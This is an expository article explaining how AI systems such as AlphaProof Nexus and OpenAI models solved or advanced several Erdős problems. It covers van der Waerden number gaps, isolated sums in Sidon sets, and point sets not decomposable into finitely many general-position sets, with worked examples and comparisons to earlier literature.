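| $k$ | $W(k)$ | $W(k+1)$ | Actual gap | Gap the agent's proof guarantees |
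|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 3 |
| 4 | 35 | 178 | 143 | 4 |
| 5 | 178 | 1,132 | 954 | 5 |

The inequality also doesn't help with the size of $W(k)$. Applying it repeatedly from $W(6)=1132$ gives $W(102)\ge6268$, while Berlekamp's bound for $p=101$ gives more than $2.5\times10^{32}$. A sequence whose gaps are exactly $k$ grows only like $k^2/2$, so the variant can't settle the main question. It can't settle the ratio question either, because if $W(k)$ were $k2^k$, for example, the gaps would tend to infinity but the ratio would tend to 2.

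The known ratios increase from 3.9 to 5.1 to 6.4, and $W(k)^{1/k}$ increases from 2.1 for $k=3$ to 3.2 for $k=6$. This fits Erdős's guess, but four values are very little evidence about a limit.

### Why nobody had written it down

The proof uses only methods that were available in 1981. It may have gone unnoticed partly because a gap of $k$ is too small to help improve the bounds on $W(k)$. People working on those bounds built colourings directly for each length, at random or from algebra, and did not need to compare an optimal colouring for one length with one for the next.

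The question was also easy to overlook. Erdős put it in the last sentence of a section on combinatorial number theory, in a survey with dozens of other problems, and offered no prize for it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten until the catalogue made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The variant of Problem 138 fits that description well, although the main question is famous.

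Berlekamp had used a related trick in 1968. As Campos and colleagues explain, he lengthened his colouring by $k-1$ numbers, about half at each end, without creating a one-coloured $k$-AP. This relied on a special property of his colouring, in which one of the two colours contains no progression of length $k-1$. The agent's argument works for any colouring because the lengthened colouring only has to avoid one-coloured progressions one term longer than those the original avoids.

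### Two lengths and more colours

After the agent's proof appeared in the catalogue's discussion thread, Thomas Bloom pointed out a generalisation. Let $W(k,l)$ be the least $N$ such that every red-blue colouring of 1 to $N$ contains a red $k$-AP or a blue $l$-AP. Then, as Tsoukalas and colleagues report,

$$W(k+1,l+1)\ge W(k,l)+\min(k,l).$$

The proof is the same. During the first $\min(k,l)$ additions, both steps are smaller than $k$ and $l$, so the point $x-de$ still lies in both progressions.

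Erdős suggested studying these two-length numbers in the same 1981 paper, where he wrote that he had no non-trivial lower bound for $W(3,l)$. Bloom's inequality gives little information about that case because it raises both lengths at once, and when the red length is 3 the guaranteed gain stays at 3 however large $l$ is. Ben Green used other methods to prove that $W(3,l)$ grows faster than any power of $l$, and Zach Hunter strengthened his bound to $l^{c\log l/\log\log l}$ for some constant $c>0$. *An improved lower bound for the van der Waerden number w(3,k)* (Cao, 2026) builds on Hunter's work.

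Bloom also asked what this kind of argument can prove for $r$ colours. The original inequality still holds for the corresponding number $W_r(k)$, so $W_r(k+1)\ge W_r(k)+k$ for every $r\ge2$. If no colour works for a new number, then neither red nor blue works, and the two progressions that rule them out already lead to the contradiction.

Extra colours give slightly more. Two progressions of different colours can't have the same step, and they can't both have steps of at most $k$, since they would then meet. If all $r$ colours fail at some number, there must be $r$ different steps, and at least $r-1$ of them must exceed $k$. The largest step is then at least $k+r-1$. But each progression still has to contain an earlier new number, so a step that large is impossible during the first $k+r-1$ additions. Therefore

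$$W_r(k+1)\ge W_r(k)+k+r-1.$$

For three colours, $W_3(3)=27$, so this guarantees that $W_3(4)$ is at least 32. The true value is 293. Comparing the progressions in pairs can't improve the three-colour bound, because progressions with steps 1, $k+1$ and $k+2$ have no point in common within $k$ terms, so proving a substantially larger gap would need a different idea.

### Other progress in 2026

Problem 138 has two more growth questions besides the main one and the variant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the documentation page for the Lean statements, lists the question about the ratio and also asks whether $W(k)/2^k$ tends to infinity. (Its description of Berlekamp's bound has a misprint, $p^{2^p}$ instead of $p2^p$. For $p=3$ that would make $W(4)$ at least 6,561. The Lean statement itself is correct.)

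The new lower bound from Campos and colleagues shows that the answer to the question about $W(k)/2^k$ is yes. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the colouring and a proof. The three mathematicians then wrote their own proof by modifying an exposition of Berlekamp's.

For $p=3$, Berlekamp's method produces the pattern RRBRBBB, and repeating it three times colours 21 numbers with no single-coloured 4-AP. If the step of a 4-AP is not a multiple of 7, the progression hits four different places in the pattern, and no such four places have the same colour. If the step is a multiple of 7, the progression spans at least 22 numbers, so it doesn't fit. $W(4)$ is therefore at least 22, compared with the lower bound of 12 from the agent's inequality.

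Berlekamp used a field with $2^p$ elements, a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. He chose an element $\alpha$ whose powers run through all the nonzero members of the field, and coloured $n$ red if $\alpha^n$ lies in a fixed subspace containing half of the field, and blue otherwise. When $n$ runs through an arithmetic progression, $\alpha^n$ runs through a geometric progression. If $p$ is prime, any $p$ consecutive terms of a non-constant geometric progression span the whole field, so they can't all lie in the subspace. If $p+1$ terms all lie outside it, their $p$ successive differences lie inside it and also form a geometric progression, which is impossible for the same reason.

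The new colouring combines several of these patterns. For $k=9$, Berlekamp's theorem doesn't apply because 8 is not prime, but 8 = 3 + 5. The patterns for 3 and 5 have lengths 7 and 31. The new colouring makes a number red if the two patterns agree on it and blue if they differ. The combined pattern has length 7 × 31 = 217, and eight copies of it in a row colour 1,736 numbers without a one-coloured 9-AP. When $k$ is large, the number $k-1$ is a sum of three or four different primes of roughly equal size, and the combined pattern has a length very close to $2^{k-1}$.

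This is a much stronger lower bound on $W(k)$ than the agent's result gives, but it does not improve the bound on each gap, because $W(k)$ could lie far above the new lower bound with $W(k+1)$ only slightly larger.

On the main question, the closest result is for three colours. Fox and Hunter proved in June 2026 that, for all large $k$,

$$W_3(k)>2^{k(\log^*k)/4}.$$

Here $\log^*k$ is the number of times you must take the logarithm, starting from $k$, before the result is at most 1. It is only 4 for $k=10^{80}$, but it tends to infinity, so $W_3(k)$ eventually outgrows every exponential function. Some mathematicians had conjectured that $W_r(k)^{1/k}$ tends to $r$, the number of colours. This was disproved for every $r\ge3$, but the two-colour case remained open.

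Adamczewski and Bloom included the two-colour question in their benchmark of 68 especially interesting and difficult Erdős problems. None of the five AI models they tested, which included a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved it.

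## Must a large Sidon set have many isolated sums?

Problem 152 is again about sumsets. A *Sidon set* is a set in which different pairs of members always have different sums, where order doesn't matter and a member can be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 5, 11} is an example, with the ten sums 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 22. The set {1, 2, 3} is not a Sidon set, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. A sum $s$ is *isolated* if neither $s-1$ nor $s+1$ is also a sum. For {1, 2, 5, 11}, the sums 10, 16 and 22 are isolated, and the other seven form the blocks 2–4, 6–7 and 12–13.

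In Problem 10 of their survey *On additive properties of general sequences*, Erdős, Sárközy and Vera Sós asked whether the number of isolated sums must tend to infinity as the Sidon set grows. AlphaProof Nexus proved that it must. In a large Sidon set, at least about one sum in eight is isolated.

### Crowded sums

A Sidon set with $n$ members has $n(n+1)/2$ sums, the most possible for a set of that size. If the members are far apart, as in {1, 10, 100, 1000}, all the sums are isolated. Crowded sets are more difficult. A Sidon set chosen from the numbers 1 to $N$ can have about $\sqrt N$ members and so about $N/2$ sums, all of them at most $2N$. On average, one in four numbers up to $2N$ is then a sum, and many sums therefore have neighbours.

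One isolated sum is easy to find. Let $a$ be the smallest member and $z$ the largest. The smallest sum, $2a$, has a neighbour only if $a+1$ is a member, and the largest, $2z$, has one only if $z-1$ is a member. If both were members, then $(a+1)+(z-1)$ would equal $a+z$, which a Sidon set with three or more members does not allow. So at least one of the two extreme sums is isolated, but this argument does not apply to the sums between them.

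The sums of a Sidon set can form long runs of consecutive numbers. In *On Sum Sets of Sidon Sets, II*, Erdős, Sárközy and Sós (1995) built an infinite Sidon set whose sums up to $n$ include a run of more than $n^{1/3}/50$ numbers, for all large $n$. To make a chosen number a sum, they added two new members equally far from half of it, with enough choice of distance to avoid repeating an existing sum. They also proved that for large $N$, a Sidon set chosen from 1 to $N$ can't have a run of more than $200\sqrt N$ sums. In *Sumsets of Sidon sets*, Ruzsa (1996) found examples with runs of a constant times $\sqrt N$, so the upper bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

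The closest earlier result to problem 152 is in *On sum sets of Sidon sets. I* (1994), where Erdős, Sárközy and Sós proved that at least $cn^2$ of the sums $s$ have no sum at $s-1$, for some constant $c>0$. Each such $s$ is the first number of a block, so the sums form at least $cn^2$ blocks. This doesn't show that any block consists of a single number, because $s+1$ may also be a sum. If every block had exactly two numbers, there would be about $n^2/4$ blocks and no isolated sums.

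### From sums to differences

The agent ruled this out by comparing the sumset $S=A+A$ with the set $D$ of all differences between members of $A$, including 0 and negative differences. For {1, 2, 5, 11}, $D$ consists of 0, ±1, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±9 and ±10. In a Sidon set, every nonzero difference comes from only one pair, because two pairs with the same difference would give two equal sums. So $D$ has $n(n-1)+1$ members, about twice as many as $S$.

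Let $S_k$ be the number of sums $s$ for which $s+k$ is also a sum, and define $D_k$ in the same way for differences. The agent linked the two by counting the quadruples $(a,b,c,d)$ of members of $A$ with

$$a+b+k=c+d.$$

Call their number $Q_k$. Each pair of sums $s$ and $s+k$ normally comes from four quadruples, since we can swap $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$. It comes from fewer only if one of the sums is a double such as 5 + 5, and there are only $n$ doubles. This gives

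$$4S_k-4n\le Q_k\le4S_k.$$

The same equation can be rearranged as $d-b=(a-c)+k$, which makes $a-c$ and $d-b$ two differences that are $k$ apart. By the Sidon property, a nonzero difference determines the two members it comes from. Only the difference 0 comes from $n$ pairs, and it adds fewer than $2n$ extra quadruples. Therefore

$$D_k\le Q_k\le D_k+2n.$$

So $D_k$ equals $4S_k$ to within a constant times $n$. This is the main step of the argument, because it shows that two sets with quite different structures must have nearly proportional numbers of neighbours.

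In the small example, 10 and 13 are both sums, and 5 + 5 + 3 = 2 + 11. Rearranged, this gives the differences 5 − 2 = 3 and 11 − 5 = 6, which are also three apart. With 2 and 11 swapped, it gives −6 and −3. The full counts are:

| $k$ | $S_k$ | $D_k$ | Quadruples $Q_k$ | $4S_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

$Q_k$ lies between $D_k$ and $4S_k$ every time, but those bounds are far apart because, with only four members, the errors are as large as the counts. For large $n$, the errors grow like $n$ and are negligible next to $n^2$.

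The comparison already implies the 1994 theorem on blocks. $D_1$ can't exceed the size of $D$, which is about $n^2$, so $S_1$ is at most about $n^2/4$. So at least about $n^2/4$ of the $n^2/2$ sums have no sum right after them, and each of those ends a block.

### Why the blocks cannot all be pairs

Suppose a large Sidon set had no isolated sums. Every block would then contain at least two sums. Since the $n^2/2$ sums form at least about $n^2/4$ blocks, almost every block would contain exactly two. $S_1$ would then be about $n^2/4$ and $D_1$ about $n^2$, so for almost every difference $x$, $x+1$ would also be a difference.

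It follows that $x+2$ would be a difference for almost every $x$ as well, so $D_2$ would also be about $n^2$ and $S_2$ about $n^2/4$. Half of all sums would have another sum two places further on. If the blocks are pairs, this is only possible when almost every pair has another pair right after it, with one empty place in between. The sums would look like this, with 1 for a sum and 0 for an empty place:

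$$1\,1\,0\,1\,1\,0\,1\,1\,0\,\dots$$

But in this pattern, adding *three* to almost any sum gives another sum. That would make $S_3$ about $n^2/2$ and $D_3$ about $2n^2$, which is impossible because $D$ has only about $n^2$ members. So a large Sidon set must have some isolated sums.

The agent's proof turns this into an exact count, using three facts about any finite set $X$ of integers. Here $I$ is the number of isolated members of $X$, $V$ is the number of interior members (those with neighbours on both sides), and $X_k$ is the number of members $x$ for which $x+k$ is also a member.

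1. $I+2X_1=|X|+V$
2. $4X_1+X_3\le3|X|+2X_2$
3. $2X_2\le X_3+2V+2I$

The first comes from sorting the members by how many neighbours they have. In the example, three sums are isolated, six have one neighbour and one (the number 3) has two, so both sides equal 11.

For the second, slide a window of four places along the number line, and let $w,x,y,z$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each place holds a member of $X$. Checking the sixteen possible patterns shows that

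$$w+x+y+wy+xz\ \ge\ wx+2xy+yz+wz.$$

For example, both sides are 5 for the pattern 1111 and both are 1 for 1001. Adding this up over all positions of the window gives the second fact. The differences in the example satisfy it, with 32 on the left and 49 on the right.

The third is about members two apart, $x$ and $x+2$. If $x+1$ is also a member, it is an interior one. If not, $x+1$ is a hole. Then either $x-1$ is a member, which makes $x-1$ and $x+2$ a pair of members three apart, or $x$ is isolated. Similarly, either $x+3$ is a member, which makes $x$ and $x+3$ such a pair, or $x+2$ is isolated. So each hole produces two items, each either a pair of members three apart or an isolated member. The example has two holes. The hole at 5 produces the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 7), and the hole at 11 produces the isolated sum 10 and the pair (10, 13).

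An isolated member can have a hole on each side, so it can be counted twice, which is why the inequality has $2I$. A pair three apart is counted only once, because if it came from two holes, one of the two places between its members would have to be both empty and full. In their English proof, Tsoukalas and colleagues swap these reasons, saying that the pairs can be counted twice and the isolated members only once. That would give $2X_3$ and $I$, and the cancellation below would fail, but the inequality they state is correct. They also leave out the bound $D_2\le4S_2$, which the proof needs as well as the bounds in the other direction.

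### Putting the counts together

The agent applied the second fact to the differences:

$$4D_1+D_3\le3|D|+2D_2.$$

Replacing each $D_k$ by $4S_k$, with a generous allowance for the errors, gives an inequality about sums:

$$16S_1+4S_3\le3|D|+8S_2+100n.$$

By the third fact, $8S_2$ is at most $4S_3+8V+8I$, where $V$ and $I$ now refer to the sums. The terms $4S_3$ cancel. By the first fact, $16S_1$ equals $8|S|+8V-8I$, so the terms $8V$ cancel too, leaving

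$$16I\ \ge\ 8|S|-3|D|-100n.$$

Since $|S|$ is at least $n^2/2$ and $|D|$ is at most $n^2$, the right-hand side is at least $4n^2-3n^2-100n=n^2-100n$.

For {1, 2, 5, 11}, $16I$ is 48 and $8|S|-3|D|$ is 80 − 39 = 41, so the inequality holds even without the error term. With the error term, the lower bound is 41 − 400, which is negative and therefore useless for such a small set.

### One sum in eight

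Let $f(n)$ be the smallest number of isolated sums that a Sidon set with $n$ members can have. The theorem in the preprint is

$$f(n)\ge\frac{n^2-100n-16}{16}.$$

The extra 16 is a correction at zero, probably needed because Lean's subtraction stops at zero. If 0 is in $A$, Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0, which is a sum, so 0 never counts as isolated. The formal count can therefore be one lower than the true count, which makes a difference of 16 in the inequality.

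The $100n$ is much larger than necessary. With the error terms above and the exact sizes of $S$ and $D$, the same argument gives $16I\ge n^2-23n-3$. The last two columns of the table show the number of isolated sums that each version guarantees.

| Members | Sums | Agent's bound | With smaller error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | none | 85 |
| 101 | 5,151 | 6 | 493 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 56,249 | 61,063 |
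| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 6,187,499 | 6,235,625 |

Both bounds approach $n^2/16$, one eighth of all the sums. This is far more than Erdős and colleagues asked for, since a lower bound growing like $\log n$ would have answered their question. Bloom's catalogue already included the remark that there may even be a constant times $n^2$ isolated sums. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152*, the documentation page for the Lean statements, lists the original question and this stronger version as separate theorems and credits the agent with formal proofs of both. The proof uses nothing more advanced than counting, but finding it was expensive, and the cost varied a lot between runs.

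Since there are only about $n^2/2$ sums in total, $f(n)$ grows quadratically, and only the constant, which is at least 1/16, remains to be found. A rough estimate that treats the sums of the densest Sidon sets as randomly scattered gives about $0.23n^2$ isolated sums, or 46% of the total. If that is right, the constant is at most about 0.23, but a specially built set might have fewer isolated sums.

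### Infinite sets and squared gaps

Bloom's entry also mentions a version for infinite Sidon sets cut off at some point. The first $n$ members of an infinite Sidon set form a finite Sidon set, so the theorem applies to their sums. However, later members create new sums, which can be adjacent to sums that were isolated before. Only isolated sums smaller than the next member are certain to stay isolated, and the theorem does not establish how many are that small. The one-sided theorem also needed a separate proof for infinite sets, for which Erdős and colleagues obtained the bound $cA(N)^2$ only for infinitely many $N$, where $A(N)$ is the number of members up to $N$. In May 2026 the infinite version of problem 152 was still on Google DeepMind's list of statements to write in Lean.

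Two other questions in the survey by Erdős and colleagues concern the same blocks and gaps. One is whether there are Sidon sets whose squared block lengths add up to more than any fixed multiple of $n^2$. The agent's theorem doesn't answer this, because a few very long blocks could contribute most of the total even if a large share of the sums is isolated.

The other, now problem 153 in the catalogue, is whether the average squared gap between consecutive sums must tend to infinity as the set grows, where the average is the total of the squared gaps divided by the number of sums. For {1, 2, 5, 11} the gaps are 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 6, their squares add up to 66, and dividing by 10 gives 6.6. The catalogue listed this problem as open in December 2025. An isolated sum has gaps of at least 2 on either side, so many isolated sums keep the average above a constant greater than 1. Proving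 that the average tends to infinity would require showing that much longer gaps are common enough.

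## When is a set of points a finite union of sets with no three on a line?

Problem 846 is also about dividing a set into parts, but the set now consists of points in the plane. Points are in *general position* if no three of them lie on a line. The points of the parabola $y=x^2$ are in general position, because a line meets a parabola at most twice. But in a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns, a subset in general position can include at most two points from each row, so it has at most 200 of the 10,000 points.

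Suppose $A$ is an infinite set of points and, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, any $n$ points of $A$ include at least $\varepsilon n$ with no three on a line. Must $A$ be a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? An infinite grid doesn't meet the condition, since the largest share of points with no three on a line tends to 0 for larger and larger squares. Erdős posed the question with Jaroslav Nešetřil and Vojtěch Rödl, and it appeared in his 1992 survey, *Some of my favourite problems in various branches of combinatorics*. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no, using a set for which $\varepsilon$ is 1/2.

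The Lean version closely follows the English. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 846*, the statement's documentation page, defines general position by a condition on any three different points. Nothing in the statement is as ambiguous as "density" was in problems 125 and 741.

### Why one might expect a yes

If $A$ is a union of $r$ sets in general position, then at least $n/r$ of any $n$ points of $A$ lie in the same set, so $A$ has the property with $\varepsilon=1/r$. The problem is whether the converse holds.

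Removing points in rounds divides $n$ points into sets in general position, but the number of sets may grow with $n$. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, each round can remove a set in general position containing at least half of the remaining points. A million points are gone after 20 rounds, which gives 20 sets, but a trillion points may take 40 rounds. An infinite set needs a number of sets that doesn't grow with $n$, and the question is whether a cleverer division can always achieve this.

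It can for some properties, such as linear independence. Alfred Horn proved in 1955 that if every finite subset of a set of vectors contains a linearly independent subset with at least $1/r$ of its members, then the whole set is a union of $r$ linearly independent sets. Three points $(x,y)$ are on a line exactly when the three vectors $(x,y,1)$ are linearly dependent. However, having no three points on a line only restricts triples, so Horn's theorem does not cover it.

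*On Pisier type problems* (Sales, 2023) traces the general question to harmonic analysis. In 1983 Gilles Pisier called a set of integers *free* if different finite subsets always have different sums. For example, {1, 2, 4} is free, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Suppose every finite subset A of a set S contains a free set with at least a fixed positive fraction of A's elements. Pisier asked whether S must then be a finite union of free sets. This was still open in 2023.

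Erdős, Nešetřil and Rödl asked the same question about other properties, and they knew that the answer could be no. In *On Pisier type problems and results* (1990), they constructed a sequence that is not a finite union of sum-free sequences, although every finite part of it has a sum-free subset containing a fixed fraction of its members. (A sequence is sum-free if no member is a sum of other, distinct members.) They also expected the answer to be no for arithmetic progressions. According to *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales-Jewett cubes* (Reiher, Rödl and Sales, 2023), this was because a positive answer would have given a surprising new way to deduce Szemerédi's theorem, that every set of positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, from van der Waerden's much easier theorem. So by 1992 there was more reason to expect a counterexample than a proof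 for points in the plane.

### A point for every pair of numbers

The agent started with an increasing sequence of numbers and turned every pair $x,y$ from it into a point:

$$P_{xy}=(x+y,\ x^2+xy+y^2).$$

The set $A$ contains all these points. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 form three pairs, whose points are

- $P_{12}=(3,7)$,
- $P_{14}=(5,21)$,
- $P_{24}=(6,28)$.

The slope from the first point to the second is 14/2 = 7, and the slope from the second to the third is 7/1 = 7, so the three points lie on a line. The slope 7 is also 1 + 2 + 4.

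This happens for any three numbers $a,b,c$. The slope between $P_{ab}$ and $P_{bc}$ is

$$\frac{(b^2+bc+c^2)-(a^2+ab+b^2)}{(b+c)-(a+b)}=\frac{(c-a)(c+a)+b(c-a)}{c-a}=a+b+c.$$

Permuting the letters doesn't change $a+b+c$, so the line from $P_{bc}$ to $P_{ca}$ has the same slope, and all three points are on one line.

We can think of the numbers as the vertices of a graph and the pairs as its edges. Each edge gives a point, and the three edges of a triangle give three points on a line.

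There is a geometric reason why such a formula exists. Take some points in space, no four of them in one plane, and draw the line through every two of them. Then cut all these lines with a new plane. Any three of the original points span a plane, which meets the cutting plane in a line, so the three connecting lines hit the cutting plane in three points on that line. The agent's formula does this for points of the form $(t,t^2,t^3)$. Both coordinates of $P_{xy}$ are slopes, since

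$$x+y=\frac{x^2-y^2}{x-y},\qquad x^2+xy+y^2=\frac{x^3-y^3}{x-y},$$

and together they give the direction of the line through the points for $x$ and $y$. Recording directions amounts to cutting with a plane infinitely far away. Five points in space produce ten points and ten lines in this way, which is the configuration in Desargues's theorem from the 17th century.

### Ruling out accidental lines

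The proof also needs the converse, that three points of $A$ lie on a line only if their pairs form a triangle. This is false for the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} all add to 7, so their points (7, 43), (7, 39) and (7, 37) lie on a vertical line, although no two of the pairs share a number.

The agent avoided such accidents by using a sequence that grows very fast. In the proof given by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the condition for three points to lie on a line is a polynomial equation in the numbers involved. The proof splits into cases according to whether the largest number belongs to one, two or all three of the pairs. In each case, the term with the highest power of that number is too large for the other terms to cancel.

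Fast growth is only necessary when one of the pairs has no number in common with the other two. To see this, consider a line $Y=mX-n$. Multiplying out shows that $P_{xy}$ lies on it exactly when the cubic

$$g(t)=t^3-mt^2+nt$$

has the same value at $x$ and $y$. For the line through the three points above, the cubic is $t^3-7t^2+14t$, and its value is 8 at 1, 2 and 4. Now suppose that the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} both give points on the line. Then $g$ has the same value at $a$, $b$ and $c$. A cubic takes no value more than three times, so if a third pair on the line contains any of these numbers, it must be {a, c}, which completes the triangle. Vertical lines cause no trouble here either, because two different pairs that share a number have different sums.

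For three pairs {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f} with no number in common, let $f$ be the largest number. The condition for a line then contains the term

$$(c+d-a-b)\,f^2,$$

and all the other terms contain $f$ at most to the first power. If the sequence grows fast enough, the largest of $a,b,c,d$ outweighs the other three, so the bracket is not zero, and $f^2$ dominates the rest. The remaining case, where two pairs share a number and the third is separate, is similar.

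Powers of 10 grow fast enough for this, and the agent's sequence grows much faster. Fast growth is a convenient way to satisfy the condition, but it isn't necessary. If we choose the numbers one at a time, each new number only has to avoid the solutions of finitely many linear and quadratic equations, so almost any choice works.

### Half of the points are always in general position

Any $n$ points of $A$ correspond to a graph with $n$ edges. The points are in general position exactly when the graph contains no triangle, so it is enough to find a triangle-free set of at least half the edges.

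This is a standard lemma. Place the vertices one at a time on two sides, putting each new vertex opposite at least half of its neighbors already placed. Each edge is counted exactly once, when its second endpoint is placed, so at least half of all the edges run between the two sides. These edges form a *bipartite* graph, which can't contain a triangle because changing sides three times can't bring you back to the side where you started.

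The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 give six points, one for each edge between two of the numbers. If we put 1 and 2 on the left and 4 and 8 on the right, four edges join the two sides. Their points are (5, 21), (9, 73), (6, 28) and (10, 84), and no three of these lie on a line.

So $A$ satisfies the assumption of the problem with $\varepsilon=1/2$. No larger $\varepsilon$ works for this set because, by Mantel's theorem, a graph with $v$ vertices and no triangle has at most $v^2/4$ edges. For example, 100 numbers from the sequence give 4,950 points, of which at most 2,500, or 50.5%, can be chosen with no three on a line. This share approaches one half as more numbers are included.

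### Every finite division fails

Ramsey's theorem, published in 1930, implies that if we colour the edges of an infinite complete graph with finitely many colours, some triangle has all three edges in the same colour. Suppose $A$ were a union of $r$ sets in general position. We could then assign each set its own colour and give each pair of numbers the colour of a set that contains its point. The edges of a one-coloured triangle would correspond to three collinear points in the same set, which is a contradiction.

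The part of Ramsey's theorem that the agent needed has a short proof. Pick any number $x$ from the sequence. It belongs to infinitely many pairs, and there are only $r$ colours, so infinitely many of those pairs have the same colour, say red. Let $Y$ be the set of numbers that form a red pair with $x$. If two members of $Y$ form a red pair, they make a red triangle with $x$. If not, the pairs within $Y$ use at most $r-1$ colours, and since $Y$ is infinite, we can repeat the argument inside it. Once only one colour is left, any three numbers form a triangle in that colour.

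The same argument works for finite parts of the sequence. For the five numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, two sets are enough. If we arrange the numbers in a circle, the five points from neighbouring numbers form one set with no three on a line, and the five points from the other pairs form another. With a sixth number there are 15 points, and however we divide them into two sets, one set contains three points on a line. Three sets are not enough for 17 or more numbers, four are not enough for 66 or more, and five are not enough for 327 or more.

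The number of sets therefore grows without limit, but slowly. The first 1,000 numbers of the sequence give 499,500 points, which need at least six sets. Ten are enough. If the numbers are labelled from 0 to 999 in binary, with ten digits each, the pairs can be sorted into ten classes by the first digit in which their labels differ. Within each class, every pair joins a label with 0 in that place to a label with 1, so the class is bipartite and its points are in general position. By comparison, removing half of the points in each round could take 19 rounds, and so give 19 sets.

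### OpenAI's counterexample

A copy of the catalogue's entry, *Problem #846*, from 16 January 2026 credits the problem to Erdős, Nešetřil and Rödl and lists no solution. DeepMind's team announced the agent's counterexample in the problem's discussion thread. The preprint doesn't date the post, but it presumably appeared between early February, the date of the version of the collection the team used, and 21 May, the date of the preprint.

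An internal OpenAI model independently found a counterexample, which became public in February 2026. It is also an infinite set that cannot be divided into finitely many sets in general position, even though every finite subset has a fixed fraction of its points in general position. OpenAI's write-up presents the construction as a new proof, not the first solution. That description fits both companies' results, because the answer also follows from a projection argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales, as a participant in the catalogue's discussion pointed out. Their paper dates from November 2023, which affects how many of the nine results count as new answers. Rödl was also one of the three people who posed problem 846.

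### From tic-tac-toe to points in the plane

Reiher and colleagues worked with tic-tac-toe boards in many dimensions. The ordinary board has nine points, each with two coordinates that can be 1, 2 or 3. A board in $n$ dimensions has $3^n$ points, each with $n$ such coordinates. A *combinatorial line* is a set of three points in which one or more coordinates run through 1, 2, 3 together and the rest stay the same, such as (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 1).

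The Hales–Jewett theorem says that for any number $r$ of colours, every colouring of a board of sufficiently high dimension contains a one-coloured combinatorial line. So a large board can't be a union of $r$ sets in general position. But whole boards fail the other requirement, because Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved that any fixed share of the points contains a combinatorial line once the dimension is high enough. Reiher and colleagues therefore had to choose only some of the points. For every $r$ and every $\mu<2/3$, they constructed a subset of a board with two properties:

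- every colouring of the subset with $r$ colours contains a one-coloured combinatorial line;
- every part of the subset contains at least a share $\mu$ of its points with no line among them, even if coordinates may also run backwards, as 3, 2, 1.

Allowing backward coordinates covers every set of three board points on a straight line. Wherever the two outer points differ in a coordinate, the middle point's value lies strictly between theirs, so the three values must be 1, 2 and 3, in increasing or decreasing order.

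The last step is to move these sets into the plane. A linear projection sends lines to lines or single points, and almost every projection of a finite set keeps its points separate and puts no new triple on a line. So we can project one such set for each $r=1,2,3,\dots$ and place the images in the plane so that no line passes through three points unless all three come from the same image. Their union is a counterexample to problem 846 for any $\varepsilon$ below 2/3.

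This $\varepsilon$ is better than the agent's 1/2 and nearly the best possible. Any counterexample must contain three points on a line, and a subset with no three on a line can include only two of them, so $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 2/3. But the agent's proof is much easier. It needs only Ramsey's theorem for triangles and the bipartite lemma, whereas Reiher and colleagues built their sets step by step with an elaborate technique called the partite construction.

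Noga Alon and Erdős asked the same question about Sidon sets, the sets from problem 152. *Unavoidable subgraphs in Ramsey graphs* (2025) gives counterexamples for every share below 3/4. There are none above 3/4, because a set that is not a finite union of Sidon sets contains three or four numbers with $a+b=c+d$, and at least one of them must be removed to leave a Sidon set.

The 2023 paper was mainly about the version for arithmetic progressions, which has its own entry in the catalogue. The paper settled that question directly, but a copy of the entry, *Problem #847*, still listed no solution in January 2026. Since even that entry didn't link to the paper, readers of the entry for problem 846 had little chance of learning that its answer was already within reach.

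## Can shifting a set make almost every integer a multiple of one of its members?

Problem 26 is also about divisibility, this time the multiples of a set, meaning the integers divisible by at least one of its members. The multiples of {4, 6} are 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 20, 24 and so on. They make up four of every twelve consecutive integers, so their density is 1/3. Adding 1 to both members gives {5, 7}, whose multiples have density 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/35, or about 31%. The multiples of an infinite set can have density 1. Those of the primes do, because every integer above 1 is a multiple of a prime.

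*On Behrend sequences* (Hall and Tenenbaum, 1992) calls a sequence of integers above 1 a Behrend sequence if almost all integers (a set of density 1) have a divisor in it. The paper quotes Erdős's remark that a necessary and sufficient condition for this seems very difficult to find. Erdős and Gérald Tenenbaum later asked whether every infinite set becomes a Behrend sequence if one adds a suitable $k\ge1$ to all its members. By the time the question appeared in Erdős's 1995 survey, *Some of My Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry*, Imre Ruzsa had found a counterexample. AlphaProof Nexus settled a harder variant by constructing a set whose reciprocals add up to infinity and for which every shift leaves more than a quarter of the integers without a divisor in the shifted set.

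### Ruzsa's counterexample

Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #26*, a copy of the catalogue's entry from January 2026, describes Ruzsa's set $n_1<n_2<\cdots$. Every member is even. From the second member on, $n_l+1$ is a multiple of 3; from the third on, $n_l+2$ is a multiple of 5; from the fourth on, $n_l+3$ is a multiple of 7; and so on through the primes. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such numbers exist, and the smallest choices begin 2, 8, 38, 158, 788.

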